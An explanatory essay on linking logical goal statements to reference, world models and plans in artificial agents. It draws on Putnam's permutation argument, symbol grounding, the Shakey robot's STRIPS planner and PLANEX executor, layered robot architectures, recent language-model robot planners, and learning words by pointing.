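# From a rule in logic to an action in the world: reference, models and plans in artificial agents

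## What a rule written in logic leaves unsaid

An artificial agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Somebody has to give it those goals, and since about 1970 engineers have sometimes written them as sentences of formal logic. Logic is useful for this because each sentence has a definite structure, a computer can derive consequences from it mechanically, and a designer can sometimes prove that a machine's behaviour will satisfy it. But nothing in the sentence itself connects it to the things it is supposed to be about, or specifies which movements would make it true. Philosophers of language have worked on the first problem by studying how words come to name things. Researchers in robotics and planning have worked on the second by studying how a machine can predict the effects of its actions, choose among them and keep to its choice.

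A household rule shows the gaps. A family has a robot with a camera, wheels and a gripper. The family wants no glass cup to be on the floor at closing time, which is nine in the evening, when everyone goes to bed.

### The cup rule in logic

First-order logic is the standard formal language for talk about objects, their properties and the relations between them. In it the cup rule becomes

∀x ((Glass(x) ∧ Cup(x)) → ¬On(x, floor, closing))

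which reads: for every thing x, if x is glass and x is a cup, then x is not on the floor at closing time. The words "floor" and "closing" are *names*, and each stands for a single thing, here a surface and a moment. "Glass", "Cup" and "On" are *predicates*. The first two apply to one thing at a time; "On" takes a thing, a surface and a moment together. The sign ∀ is a *quantifier*, which extends the claim to everything under discussion. Its partner ∃ means "there is at least one", and with it the family could write the same rule as a denial: ¬∃x (Glass(x) ∧ Cup(x) ∧ On(x, floor, closing)).

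The English spelling only helps human readers. A programmer could replace "Cup" with "P7" throughout the robot's memory and every proof would still go through. An *interpretation* turns the marks into a claim about a kitchen. It starts with a domain, the collection of things under discussion, and assigns an object from the domain to each name, a set of objects to each one-place predicate, and a set of ordered triples to a three-place predicate like "On". A sentence such as "Cup(a)" is true if the object assigned to "a" belongs to the set assigned to "Cup". Logicians call a set of sentences a theory, and an interpretation that makes all of them true a *model* of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* also describes an *intended* model, the one in which every word refers to what the speaker meant by it.

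*Reference* is the relation between a term and the thing in the world that it names. An interpretation is a complete list of such pairings. It does not include how a pairing came to hold, or why one list should be the right one for this robot.

### Swapping two objects

Suppose that at nine o'clock a glass tumbler is in the cupboard and a steel spoon is on the kitchen floor. We name the tumbler "a" and the spoon "b", and the domain contains only the tumbler, the spoon, the kitchen floor and nine o'clock. The middle column below gives the intended interpretation, and the right-hand column gives the same interpretation with the tumbler and the spoon swapped throughout.

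| Term | Intended interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a | the tumbler | the spoon |
| b | the spoon | the tumbler |
| floor | the kitchen floor | the kitchen floor |
| closing | nine o'clock | nine o'clock |
| Glass | {tumbler} | {spoon} |
| Cup | {tumbler} | {spoon} |
| On | {(spoon, kitchen floor, nine o'clock)} | {(tumbler, kitchen floor, nine o'clock)} |

"Cup(a)" is true in the middle column because the tumbler is in the set {tumbler}, and true on the right because the spoon is in the set {spoon}. "On(b, floor, closing)" is true in both columns. The cup rule is also true in both. It is true on the right because the only thing in the sets for "Glass" and "Cup" is the spoon, and no triple for "On" contains the spoon.

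The same holds for every sentence of the language. A simple sentence keeps its truth value because the swap moves the named objects and the members of the sets together. "Not", "and" and "if" build longer sentences whose truth values depend only on those of their parts. Quantifiers range over the whole domain, which has the same members after the swap. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this the basis of his *permutation argument* in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, describes it as shuffling objects under fixed labels, and traces related arguments back to Gottlob Frege in 1893 and to Max Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928.

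The objects don't have to be household things either. Any consistent theory with countably many sentences has a model that contains only natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-sentence theory in which the sprinters Bolt and Powell are Jamaican and Gatlin is not. If "Bolt" refers to 3, "Powell" to 5 and "Gatlin" to 4, and "is Jamaican" applies to the odd numbers, all three sentences are true.

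A programmer who notices the swap will want to add more sentences, such as "cups hold water", "no spoon is a cup" and "somebody bought a in March", but no added sentence can settle which of the two objects "a" names. Each new predicate is assigned its own set of objects, and the swap applies to those sets too, so the spoon ends up in the set assigned to "holds water".

The table describes a single moment, but the two interpretations can still give the rule the same truth value when something moves. If the tumbler falls to the floor before nine, the intended set for "On" gains a triple containing the tumbler, the swapped set gains the matching triple containing the spoon, and the rule becomes false under both. Putnam argued more generally that if a swap is carried out in every possible situation, each sentence keeps its truth value in each. Button reports a difficulty that Vann McGee raised.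 A name should refer to the same object in every situation, so the same swap has to work in all of them, and it cannot work in a situation where the spoon exists but the tumbler was never made. This rules out many rival interpretations, but not those that swap objects that exist in exactly the same situations.

Putnam argued that adding a sentence about reference itself, such as "the word 'Cup' refers to the things that cause the robot to produce the word 'Cup'", is just adding more theory. "Refers" and "cause" are predicates too, and they have swapped readings like the rest. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this reply missed the difference between conforming to a constraint and making a written statement of it true. For Lewis, a constraint on reference is effective when the right interpretation conforms to it, whether or not anybody has written it down. His own constraint concerned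 the objects. Some classes of things mark real similarities and others are miscellaneous, and an interpretation is better, other things being equal, the less it relies on miscellaneous classes. In a house with six glass cups, swapping one of them for the spoon makes "Cup" refer to five cups and a spoon, which is a miscellaneous class. Other philosophers prefer a causal constraint, on which a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection with its use.

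Putnam aimed the argument at one form of realism, the view that the world is the way it is regardless of anyone's theory of it. He never held that words fail to refer, and he eventually gave the argument up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quote him conceding in 2015 that a theory might be ideal as far as anyone can tell and still be false. His change of mind doesn't affect the mathematics of the swap, which is what matters to an engineer, along with Lewis's distinction. Building the camera and its software so that cups cause the symbol "Cup" to appear changes the facts, while typing a sentence about causes into the robot's memory only adds another string that the swap can reinterpret.

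As *The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* points out, the permutation argument works if the only role of a name's reference is to help settle which sentences are true. A robot cannot ignore the problem this argument raises, because it also needs a name's reference to determine which object its gripper should close on. If it is supposed to pick up a tumbler from the floor and lifts a spoon instead, the tumbler stays on the floor.

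### A dictionary in one language

The swap shows that an outsider who surveys the interpretations will find too many that fit. The psychologist Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, started from the position of the machine, which has no interpretation to begin with. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains characters by means of other characters, so the search never reaches what any of them means. Harnad thought this difficult but possible, since codebreakers manage something like it with the help of a first language and a general idea of what people write about. He thought it impossible to learn Chinese that way as a *first* language, and he took that to be the position of a machine that has only symbols and rules for manipulating them by their shape. In a footnote he extended the claim from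 the dictionary to the whole of Chinese literature and anything else that people can write down in symbols.

He asked how the interpretation of a machine's symbols could belong to the machine itself, when it ordinarily depends on what they mean to the people who read them. This is the *symbol grounding problem*, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it directly to first-order logic. The family understands the cup rule in the robot's memory, but so far the robot can only connect the rule's symbols to other symbols, as in the dictionary.

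Language models have since learned to handle Chinese very well, largely from text. This weakens Harnad's argument if it is read as saying that fluent use of words requires grounding, but his claim was narrower. He wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind, and that engineers need nothing more if symbols alone produce all the performance they want, as in an automated dictionary. He expected grounding to bring gains in robotics and machine vision. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's argument was also limited to symbolic systems, whereas John Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument of 1980 was aimed at neural networks too. Harnad's argument still applies to the household robot, because the family wants it to act in the house rather than produce text.

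His proposed remedy requires only some words to be connected directly to the world. A learning system, which he suggested could be a neural network, learns to detect the features that distinguish horses from things easily confused with them, and the name "horse" is attached to the detector's output. "Stripes" gets its own detector. "Zebra" can then be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats whole dictionaries as networks of words linked by their definitions, and looks for a kernel of words from which all the others can be defined. Only words in the kernel need to get their meaning from outside the dictionary, and in general not all of them do.

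Lewis had described the same dependence for names. A detective who says that "Jack the Ripper" is whoever did certain things gives the new name a referent, provided that the older words in the description already have theirs. The rival causal account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sets out, requires no description. Somebody names an object, typically while looking at it, and later speakers learn the name from earlier ones. On either account, the first links between words and things have to come from something other than words. For the robot, they might come from a person who points at cups (philosophers call this *ostension*) or from thousands of labelled photographs.

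### Being true and being made true

Even if the robot's symbol "Cup" refers to cups, "floor" to the floor and "closing" to nine o'clock on its clock, and it can look round the kitchen and report whether the rule holds, it still has no reason to move. The rule is true on any evening when a child has picked the tumbler up. It is also true every evening in a house whose owners drink only from steel, because a claim about all glass cups is true when there are none. Whether a sentence is true depends on its interpretation and on the state of the kitchen at nine. An agent *makes* it true only if the agent's own actions are part of why the kitchen is in that state.

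Harnad, drawing on Wittgenstein, distinguished behaving in accordance with a rule from following one. A thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule doesn't appear anywhere inside it. Following a rule, in his sense, requires an explicit representation of the rule that helps produce the behaviour. The household that drinks from steel behaves in accordance with the cup rule without following it. The robot has the rule in its memory as a sentence, but no behaviour results from it.

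To act on the sentence, the robot first needs a *world model*, an internal description of its surroundings and how they change. This would include where the camera last saw the cups, that the cat knocks things off the table, that a cup stays where the gripper leaves it unless something disturbs it, and that wet glass slips. The cup rule contains none of this. A world model differs from a logician's model, which is an interpretation that makes certain sentences true and can have just three numbers as its objects. A world model is a description and can be wrong, for example when it still lists the tumbler as safe in the cupboard after the cat has knocked it out. An engineer may well write the world model in first-order logic too, but its sentences then have many models in the logician's sense. Swapping the tumbler and the spoon throughout any of these gives another model, so even a larger description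 doesn't settle which object each name refers to, and the robot still needs its camera to make that link.

The robot next needs a *plan*, a structured set of actions that, according to the world model, would bring about the goal. It could drive to the kitchen at ten to nine, look under the table, put any glass cup it finds there in the cupboard, and look again. Several other plans would also satisfy the rule as written. The robot could lock every cup away at noon, while people still want to drink from them, or smash the tumbler, since fragments of glass are not a cup. All these plans make the sentence true at nine, so the reason for preferring one has to come from somewhere else.

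A plan made at ten to nine also has to last until nine. An *intention* is a goal or plan that an agent has settled on and does not reconsider at every step. *Commitment* is the disposition to keep an intention until a stated condition for dropping it is met. A robot without commitment may stop on its way to the kitchen to let the cat out and never resume the trip. If it is committed but the condition is badly chosen, it may keep looking under the table for a cup that the child has already put away. For this job, the robot could sensibly drop its intention when nine o'clock has come and the floor is clear, when the family has cancelled the order, or when it has good evidence that it cannot succeed. Someone has to choose these conditions, because the rule mentions no time other than nine o'clock.

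## Shakey, a robot whose goals were sentences in logic

Between 1966 and 1972, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built a wheeled robot that took its goals as sentences of first-order logic and pushed boxes around to make those sentences true. They nicknamed it Shakey, and the Computer History Museum calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. The group described it in a long series of technical reports. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the important parts.

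Shakey had a motor for each of its two drive wheels, a television camera and a range finder on a movable head, and wire "catwhiskers" that registered bumps. It had a bar for pushing but no arm. Its programs ran on a large computer that communicated with it by radio. SRI finished one version in 1969 and a far more capable one, described here, in 1971.

### A world model made of sentences

The 1971 programs all shared one world model, a set of logical sentences describing doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot itself. A box had an entry for its room, such as inroom(o1, r1), and others for its shape, its coordinates in feet and the radius of a circle drawn round it. Most entries were simple facts like these, but the model could also contain a sentence like "box 2 is either in room K2 or in room K4", or a general rule that nothing is in two places at once. For one set of experiments,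 the model began with 170 sentences, which Nilsson's collection describes as large compared with those of earlier problem-solving programs.

Some of these sentences become out of date when Shakey moves. Its coordinates change, and a sentence saying that it is next to a certain box may become false. To handle this, SRI chose a list of basic predicates, including those for position and room, and made each action routine responsible for updating only those. Every other sentence had a record of the basic facts it depended on. When a program looked up such a sentence, the system checked whether those facts were still in the model and deleted the sentence if any were gone.

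### A two-step plan

The planning program was called STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain it with a small task, fetching a box from the next room. The robot is in room R1 and the box is in R2. Door D1 joins R1 to R2, and door D2 joins R2 to a third room, R3. The world model contains:

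- INROOM(ROBOT, R1)
- INROOM(BOX1, R2)
- BOX(BOX1)
- CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)
- CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z (CONNECTS(x, y, z) → CONNECTS(x, z, y))

The last sentence says that doors work in both directions. The goal is that some box is in R1:

∃x (BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x, R1))

STRIPS also needs a description of each action, called an operator. An operator specifies what must hold before the action can start (its *preconditions*), which sentences to remove from the model afterwards (its *delete list*), and which to put in (its *add list*). The example here uses two operators.

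| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d, x, y): go through door d from room x to room y | INROOM(ROBOT, x); CONNECTS(d, x, y) | any sentence placing the robot in a room | INROOM(ROBOT, y) |
| PUSHTHRU(b, d, x, y): push object b through door d from room x to room y | INROOM(b, x); INROOM(ROBOT, x); CONNECTS(d, x, y) | any sentence placing the robot or b in a room | INROOM(ROBOT, y); INROOM(b, y) |

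Whatever is not on the delete list stays in the model, so a programmer doesn't have to state that going through a door leaves the other doors where they were.

The search starts from the goal. A theorem prover tries to derive the goal from the model and fails, because the only box is in R2. The proof would succeed if the model contained INROOM(BOX1, R1), so STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list could supply that sentence. It finds PUSHTHRU(BOX1, d, x, R1), with the door and the starting room still to be chosen. The preconditions of this push become a new goal. If x is R2 and d is D1, all of them hold except that the robot has to be in R2. GOTHRU can supply that, and its own preconditions already hold for a robot in R1 that uses door D1. STRIPS can now work forwards and write down the plan:

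1. GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2). The model loses INROOM(ROBOT, R1) and gains INROOM(ROBOT, R2).
2. PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). The model loses INROOM(ROBOT, R2) and INROOM(BOX1, R2), and gains INROOM(ROBOT, R1) and INROOM(BOX1, R1).

The theorem prover can derive the goal from the resulting model, so the search ends. If a box had been in R1 from the start, the first proof would have succeeded and STRIPS would have returned no actions.

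STRIPS supplies the procedure that the cup rule lacked for turning a sentence into something to do. But it only guarantees that the goal follows from a *predicted* model. Whether a box ends up in R1 depends on how well the operators describe the robot, which STRIPS does not check. For some of their planning experiments, Fikes and colleagues added operators for opening and closing doors, which Shakey could not do, and STRIPS used them in plans like any other operators. The operators also determine which ways of reaching a goal the planner can consider. A household robot with no operator for smashing cups would never plan to clear the floor by smashing one, even if nobody had told it that the family wants its cups whole.

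### From the plan to the wheels

Each operator had a matching routine that moved the robot. The routine for going through a door first called a navigation routine, which looked up the obstacles in the world model and computed a path round them as a series of straight lines. For each line, further routines turned the robot to the right heading and drove it forward. The lowest-level commands, TURN and ROLL, took a number of degrees or feet and drove the stepping motors. Each step moved the rim of a wheel by 1/32 of an inch. By this stage, the routines had replaced the name "D1" with a pair of coordinates, and then with a distance to roll.

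Pushing took more care, because Shakey had a reflex that stopped it from moving while a catwhisker was touching something. The pushing routine drove the robot behind the box and then forward until a front whisker made contact. The routine then switched off the reflex and rolled the robot the required distance. If the box slipped off the push bar, a second reflex stopped the robot.

The designers expected such actions to fail often, so they built the middle-level routines to handle failure. Each routine was a table that paired conditions with actions, and the condition in the top row was that the job was done. The program read down the table to the first true condition, carried out its action and usually started again from the top. A routine for reaching a door would therefore try again if the robot had stopped short, without needing a separate instruction for that case. A counter normally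 limited each row to three attempts to prevent endless repetition.

With few exceptions, these routines wrote what they had found into the world model instead of reporting success or failure to one another, and the routine that had called them then checked the model. According to Nilsson's collection, this let an error pass up to whichever level could deal with it. It also made the model's accuracy even more important, since a mistake in it would affect every level at once.

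### The triangle table

STRIPS returned a list of actions, which isn't enough to tell an executing program whether a surprise matters. If the robot finds itself somewhere unexpected, the program needs to know what each remaining step depends on. SRI stored this information in a *triangle table*. The table for the box-fetching plan, showing only the sentences that something in the plan depends on, looks like this:

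| | True at the start | Added by GOTHRU | Added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: needed for GOTHRU | INROOM(ROBOT, R1); CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | | |
| Row 2: needed for PUSHTHRU | INROOM(BOX1, R2); CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2); doors work in both directions | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | |
| Row 3: needed for the goal | BOX(BOX1) | | INROOM(BOX1, R1) |

A row lists what a step needs, and the columns show where each item comes from. The full table also records that the push leaves the robot in R1, but the executing program ignores that sentence because the goal doesn't specify where the robot should be.

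The useful parts of the table are rectangles called *kernels*. Kernel 1 is the whole first column, kernel 2 is rows 2 and 3 of the first two columns, and kernel 3 is all of row 3. The kernel for a step contains everything that must already be true for the plan to work from that step onwards, leaving out whatever the remaining steps will supply. Kernel 2, for instance, requires the robot and the box to be in R2 with a door leading to R1, but doesn't require the box to be in R1 yet, because the push will put it there.

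The executing program, PLANEX, tested the kernels against the world model after every action. It began with the last kernel and worked backwards until it found one that was true, then carried out the corresponding step.

| What the world model contains | Highest true kernel | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in R1, box in R2 | 1 | goes through the door, even if it has tried before |
| Robot and box both in R2 | 2 | pushes the box |
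| Box in R1 | 3 | stops, because the goal is reached |
| Box in R3 | none | gives up the plan and calls STRIPS again |

If a person brings the box to R1 while the robot is on its way, PLANEX can therefore skip the push. If the robot fails to get through the door, PLANEX repeats the attempt. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had already described an early version that carried out only the necessary part of a plan. The method also corrected some of the planner's mistakes. Fikes and colleagues report that STRIPS occasionally produced a plan in which one step exactly undid the step before, and that PLANEX would skip both steps because together they left the situation unchanged.

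In the terms of the cup example, PLANEX was committed to its plan until no kernel was true. It would not have switched to a better plan that appeared halfway through. (Later researchers studied when an agent should reconsider a plan that still works.) Planning again after every action would have avoided the problem, but SRI thought it would take too much computing time. STRIPS took two minutes to find a four-step plan and more than twelve to find one with seven steps.

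### Plans with the names taken out

SRI reduced these times by storing plans for reuse. Before storing a plan, the system replaced as many of its specific names as it could with variables. It then repeated the original proofs to find which variables had to stand for the same thing. In the box-fetching plan, the robot has to enter the room that contains the box, but it can push the box into a different room from the one where the robot started. The stored plan therefore covers going from any room into a neighbouring one and pushing a box from there into a third.

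Stored plans cut the time STRIPS took on one problem in a series of five from 14 minutes to under five minutes. STRIPS couldn't solve the last problem without them, but with them it produced an eleven-step plan. A blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, says that two of the paper's ideas, reasoning backwards from goals and replacing names with variables, still yield methods that beat the state of the art in planning. The post advertises its author's own 2026 conference paper, so its assessment isn't independent.

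Replacing the names with variables caused an error. Suppose a stored plan pushes one box to one place and a second box to another. If STRIPS later used the plan with both variables standing for the *same* box, it predicted that this box would be in two places at once. The boxes had different names in the original plan, so the second push did not delete the first box's position, and the general version did not delete it either. Fikes and colleagues call this an embarrassment, and they fixed it by adding the condition that the first box stays where it was only if the second box is a different one.

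PLANEX also used the version with variables, which let it adapt a plan without calling STRIPS. If somebody carried the robot from R1 to R3 before it set off, kernel 1 would still be true with R3 as the starting room and D2 as the first door. The robot would enter R2 from the other side and push the box through D1 as originally planned.

SRI planned a demonstration of this ability in its laboratory. Someone would type "Use BOX2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK", and a language program would turn the instruction into the goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2). STRIPS would plan a route through a room whose contents the model listed as unknown, and the experimenters would put an extra box in front of the next door on the robot's route. A camera routine would detect the box, name it BOX3 and record that the door was blocked. PLANEX would then find that the same general plan worked with another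 pair of doors and take the robot through the neighbouring room. The report, written before the experiment, gives only the expected results, but Nilsson adds that the group later carried out and filmed the experiment.

### What the designers supplied

Shakey's success depended on a lot of preparation. People entered the rooms, doors and known boxes into its model, with their coordinates, and wrote the predicates. The report on the world model calls the list of predicates for objects deliberately incomplete, and says the group would add to it as experiments required. Shakey could add BOX3 to its model, but it couldn't add a new *kind* of thing or a property that nobody had programmed. It also assumed that BOX3 was pushable, which the report calls perhaps optimistic.

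SRI prepared the laboratory as carefully as the model. For the first version, it used boxes and wedges with flat faces, painted red, grey or white, and lit them with evenly spaced ceiling lamps to avoid shadows. The designers had first used black paint to give the camera a strong contrast, but changed to red because the range finder needed reflected light. They put a dark moulding along the bottom of the walls and chose floor tiles without visible markings.

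The floor tiles still caused trouble. One routine checked whether a path was clear by looking for edges, or changes of brightness, in the part of the picture that showed the path. When the camera pointed steeply downwards, the routine detected the texture of the floor and reported obstacles that weren't there. The designers thought they could fix this by ignoring very short edges, but shadows and reflections could still cause false alarms. An earlier report concluded that SRI's first step towards general vision was "very small indeed".

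These camera routines were also all that connected the name "BOX1" to a box. To update the position of a box, the program pointed the camera at the coordinates in the model, separated the floor from the other regions in the picture, and worked out where the lower corners of the object stood. When it found an object unexpectedly, what it did depended on the room. In a room with unknown contents it created a new name. In a room with known contents it assigned the new position to the nearest object already in the model. A visitor who left a strange box in a known room could therefore cause Shakey to record that one of its old boxes had moved. And if somebody exchanged two boxes of the same size while the camera was off, each would keep the position it was found in and take over the other's name, much as the tumbler and the spoon exchanged names in the swapped interpretation. Shakey's link between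 names and things went through positions, and it was only reliable as long as nobody interfered. (Keeping a name attached to one physical object over time is called *anchoring*.)

Shakey's designers acknowledged its limits. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, wrote that the field had so far dealt with linear sequences of actions by one robot with one goal, in an environment that didn't change by itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that on a very good day Shakey could plan and carry out a task over a period of hours. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called the robot and its tasks quite simple in retrospect, but credited the project with prompting several lasting methods, including the A* algorithm for finding short routes.

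### Brooks's objection and the three-layer reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that researchers who give a program its symbols have already done the hard part of the work themselves. He used the example of a hungry person in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging out of reach. The problem is easy for a program that starts with the facts that people can stand on chairs and that the bananas are too high, but much harder for one that starts with a photograph of the room, because it first has to work out which features matter. Brooks proposed that robots should keep sensing the world instead of consulting a stored description of it. His own robots ran several layers of simple behaviour at once, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next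 made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places.

SRI's reports support much of the criticism. The designers chose the predicates, painted the boxes and decided which rooms could contain surprises, and the worst documented difficulties arose when the robot had to turn camera images of an ordinary floor into symbols. But the box-fetching task shows why a robot might need a stored description. The box is in another room, out of the camera's view, so a robot with no record of that room has no particular reason to go through the door.

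Several groups therefore combined the two approaches. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the design they reached largely independently. At the bottom, a controller links sensors to motors in fast loops and stores almost nothing. Above it, a sequencer chooses which loops run, using a memory of what has happened so far. The top layer, the deliberator, does the slow work of planning and predicting. Gat agreed with Brooks that stored information causes trouble when it no longer matches the world, but he wanted to keep it in the layers that could tolerate some delay. He also wanted the lower layers to detect their own failures so that the sequencer could respond. Shakey already had some of this in its reflexes and its tables of conditions. Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, later proposed extending SRI's tables into a programming language for robots that do several things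 at once.

The argument for layers has since reached the textbooks. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, rejects the design in which one perception system describes the world to one reasoning engine, because reasoning is too slow to keep up with obstacles. It also doubts, as Brooks did, that there is a description of the world independent of what an agent does with it. Its example is a delivery robot whose top layer takes a list of named places, looks up their coordinates and passes them to a middle layer, which steers towards them and turns left whenever a whisker touches something. The lower layers never handle names, so if a place can move, something has to report its new position to the top layer. The example is deliberately simple. Unlike PLANEX, its top layer goes on to the next place even if the middle layer runs out of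 time before reaching the current one.

### Language models in the planner's place

In recent systems, a language model often does the planning that STRIPS did, and a trained neural network moves the robot. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, Google's SayCan. A mobile robot with an arm had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". Given a request, a language model estimated how likely each description was to be the next step. A second trained component estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill from where it was. The system multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest result, and repeated the process. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time.

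The second estimate played the same role as a STRIPS precondition, but it was a probability learned from experience instead of a sentence written by a programmer. The designers also no longer had to list the effects of each action, but they lost the guarantee that a finished plan would reach the goal according to an explicit model. The list of skills was still fixed. SayCan was also weaker than PLANEX in that it had no general way to detect that a skill had failed when the estimate had been high.

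By 2025 the upper model could look at camera images while the robot worked. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter, Equi and colleagues (2025) placed one vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, above another that produced the movements. The upper model turned requests and spoken corrections into short commands for tasks such as clearing a table or making a sandwich. The upper model they had trained for the job followed instructions over 40% more accurately on average than OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same position. Once the robot had begun handling objects, GPT-4o sometimes lost track and labelled everything as a plate or a spoon. A model that writes fluently about kitchens can thus fail to connect a word to the right object on the table, and training on the robot's own situation helped in this comparison. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best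 systems of 2026.

Layers can also communicate without words. In Helix, which the company Figure announced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, a large vision-language model interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller network controls the upper body 200 times a second. The large model passes the small one a list of numbers that it learned to produce in training. The speeds follow Gat's division between slow and fast layers, but nobody can read the numbers as a plan, whereas an engineer could print out Shakey's triangle table and see which sentence had become false.

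*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines this kind of boundary in software agents built on language models. In these agents, a trained model produces text, and an ordinary program around it, the *runtime*, turns some of that text into actions such as searching the web or running code. The runtime also stores the agent's memory, enforces its permissions, and controls when the agent retries or stops. The model has access to any of this only if the runtime writes it into the prompt. The paper calls the boundary the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body, and contrasts this design with the brain, where prediction and control are closely connected at every level.

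The paper sees advantages in the cut. A model trained on human writing already knows a great deal about how people break tasks down, and a text boundary gives engineers a place to log actions, restrict tools and check results. But everything the model contributes has to pass through a narrow channel. Small changes in the format of a prompt or a stored memory can change the agent's behaviour even when the task is the same, and a poorly designed runtime can hide some of the model's abilities. The text may also look more informative than it is, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. The argument is conceptual and takes its evidence from earlier studies, so it doesn't establish how much any of these drawbacks matters in a given system.

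The paper describes two ways of moving away from this design. Engineers can keep the model as an adviser and leave the actions to people, which makes oversight easier, though bad advice can still do harm. Or they can train a single system to handle more of its own memory, timing and error recovery, which might make it more robust but would make it harder to inspect. Shakey's designers put the conditions for stopping, repeating and giving up in PLANEX, outside the planner, and most language-model agents are arranged similarly. But PLANEX took its conditions from the proofs that STRIPS had used to build the plan. In a language-model agent, a programmer typically writes the stopping rule separately, and nothing guarantees that it matches what the model's plan depends on.

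## Teaching a robot a word by pointing

Shakey could name a box it had never encountered, but it could not learn a word for a new *kind* of thing. People teach each other such words by ostension, pointing at examples or holding them up. If somebody shows the household robot a tumbler and says "cup", the gesture singles out the tumbler itself, which no added sentence could do. But the gesture doesn't show which feature of the tumbler the word is for.

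### What a pointing finger leaves open

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher points at something brown and says "That is called 'sepia'". The learner will understand if they already know that the teacher is explaining a colour word. Otherwise, they might think "sepia" refers to the object's shape or material, or is its personal name. The teacher could say "this *colour* is called sepia", but then the learner must already understand the word "colour". Wittgenstein concluded that a person has to know something, or be able to do something, before they can ask what a thing is called.

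W. V. Quine's example in *Word and Object* (1960) is harder to deal with. A linguist is visiting people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit". But anyone who points at a rabbit also points at an attached part of a rabbit, and at a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so "gavagai" could mean either of these and still fit every scene in which people use it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, or how many there are, but would first have to translate the local words for "same" and for numbers. Quine argued that the linguist could adjust those translations so that a rival reading of "gavagai" still fit the answers. He accepted that a working linguist would settle on "rabbit", but that choice relies on the linguist's own assumption that a short word probably names a whole, lasting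 thing that stands out from its background.

More examples help with Wittgenstein's problem, and we can calculate how much in a small case. Suppose a robot's objects come in three colours (red, blue, green), three shapes (cube, ball, cylinder) and two sizes. A teacher introduces the made-up word "dax". The robot assumes that "dax" stands for a *conjunctive* concept, a list of required attributes such as "red cube" or "small". A concept can require one of the three colours or no particular colour, which gives four options. Shape also has four options and size has three, so there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 concepts. One of them requires nothing and applies to every object.

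| What the teacher shows | Concepts that still fit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | all of them | 48 |
| a small red cube, which is a dax | those that require only "small", "red", "cube" or some combination of these, or nothing | 8 |
| a large red cube, which is a dax | "red cube", "red", "cube", "anything" | 4 |
| a red ball, which is not a dax | "cube", "red cube" | 2 |

A blue cube would decide between the last two. The choice of examples matters, since a second small red cube would have ruled out none of the eight concepts. The teacher also needs at least one counterexample, because "anything" fits every possible positive example.

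The robot could generalise from three examples mainly because of the assumption that concepts are conjunctive. Its objects come in 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 kinds. If "dax" could stand for any collection of kinds, there would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible concepts, and the same three examples would leave 32,768. Exactly half of these would include the small blue cube, and the same would be true of every other kind the robot hadn't been shown, so it would have learned nothing about any of them. If it had known from the start that "dax" was a colour word, the first cube would have been enough, as it would be for Wittgenstein's learner who already knows that "sepia" names a colour.

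Quine's alternatives never appear among the 48, because the robot's designers had already decided that words apply to whole objects.

### What the rest of the phrase adds

Teachers who point at something usually say a phrase, such as "the one on the left" or "both of those", rather than a single word. The small words in these phrases also carry information. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh have used that information in *interactive task learning*, a branch of robotics in which a robot learns new words and tasks from a person after it has been deployed.

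*Interactive Symbol Grounding with Complex Referential Expressions* (Rubavicius and Lascarides, 2022) gives the example of a teacher who points at a shape and calls it "a blue square behind both red circles". The teacher points only at the square, but the phrase also implies that the square is behind two red circles and, because of the word "both", that nothing else in view is a red circle. The learner therefore gets examples and counterexamples for words that describe shapes the teacher didn't point at.

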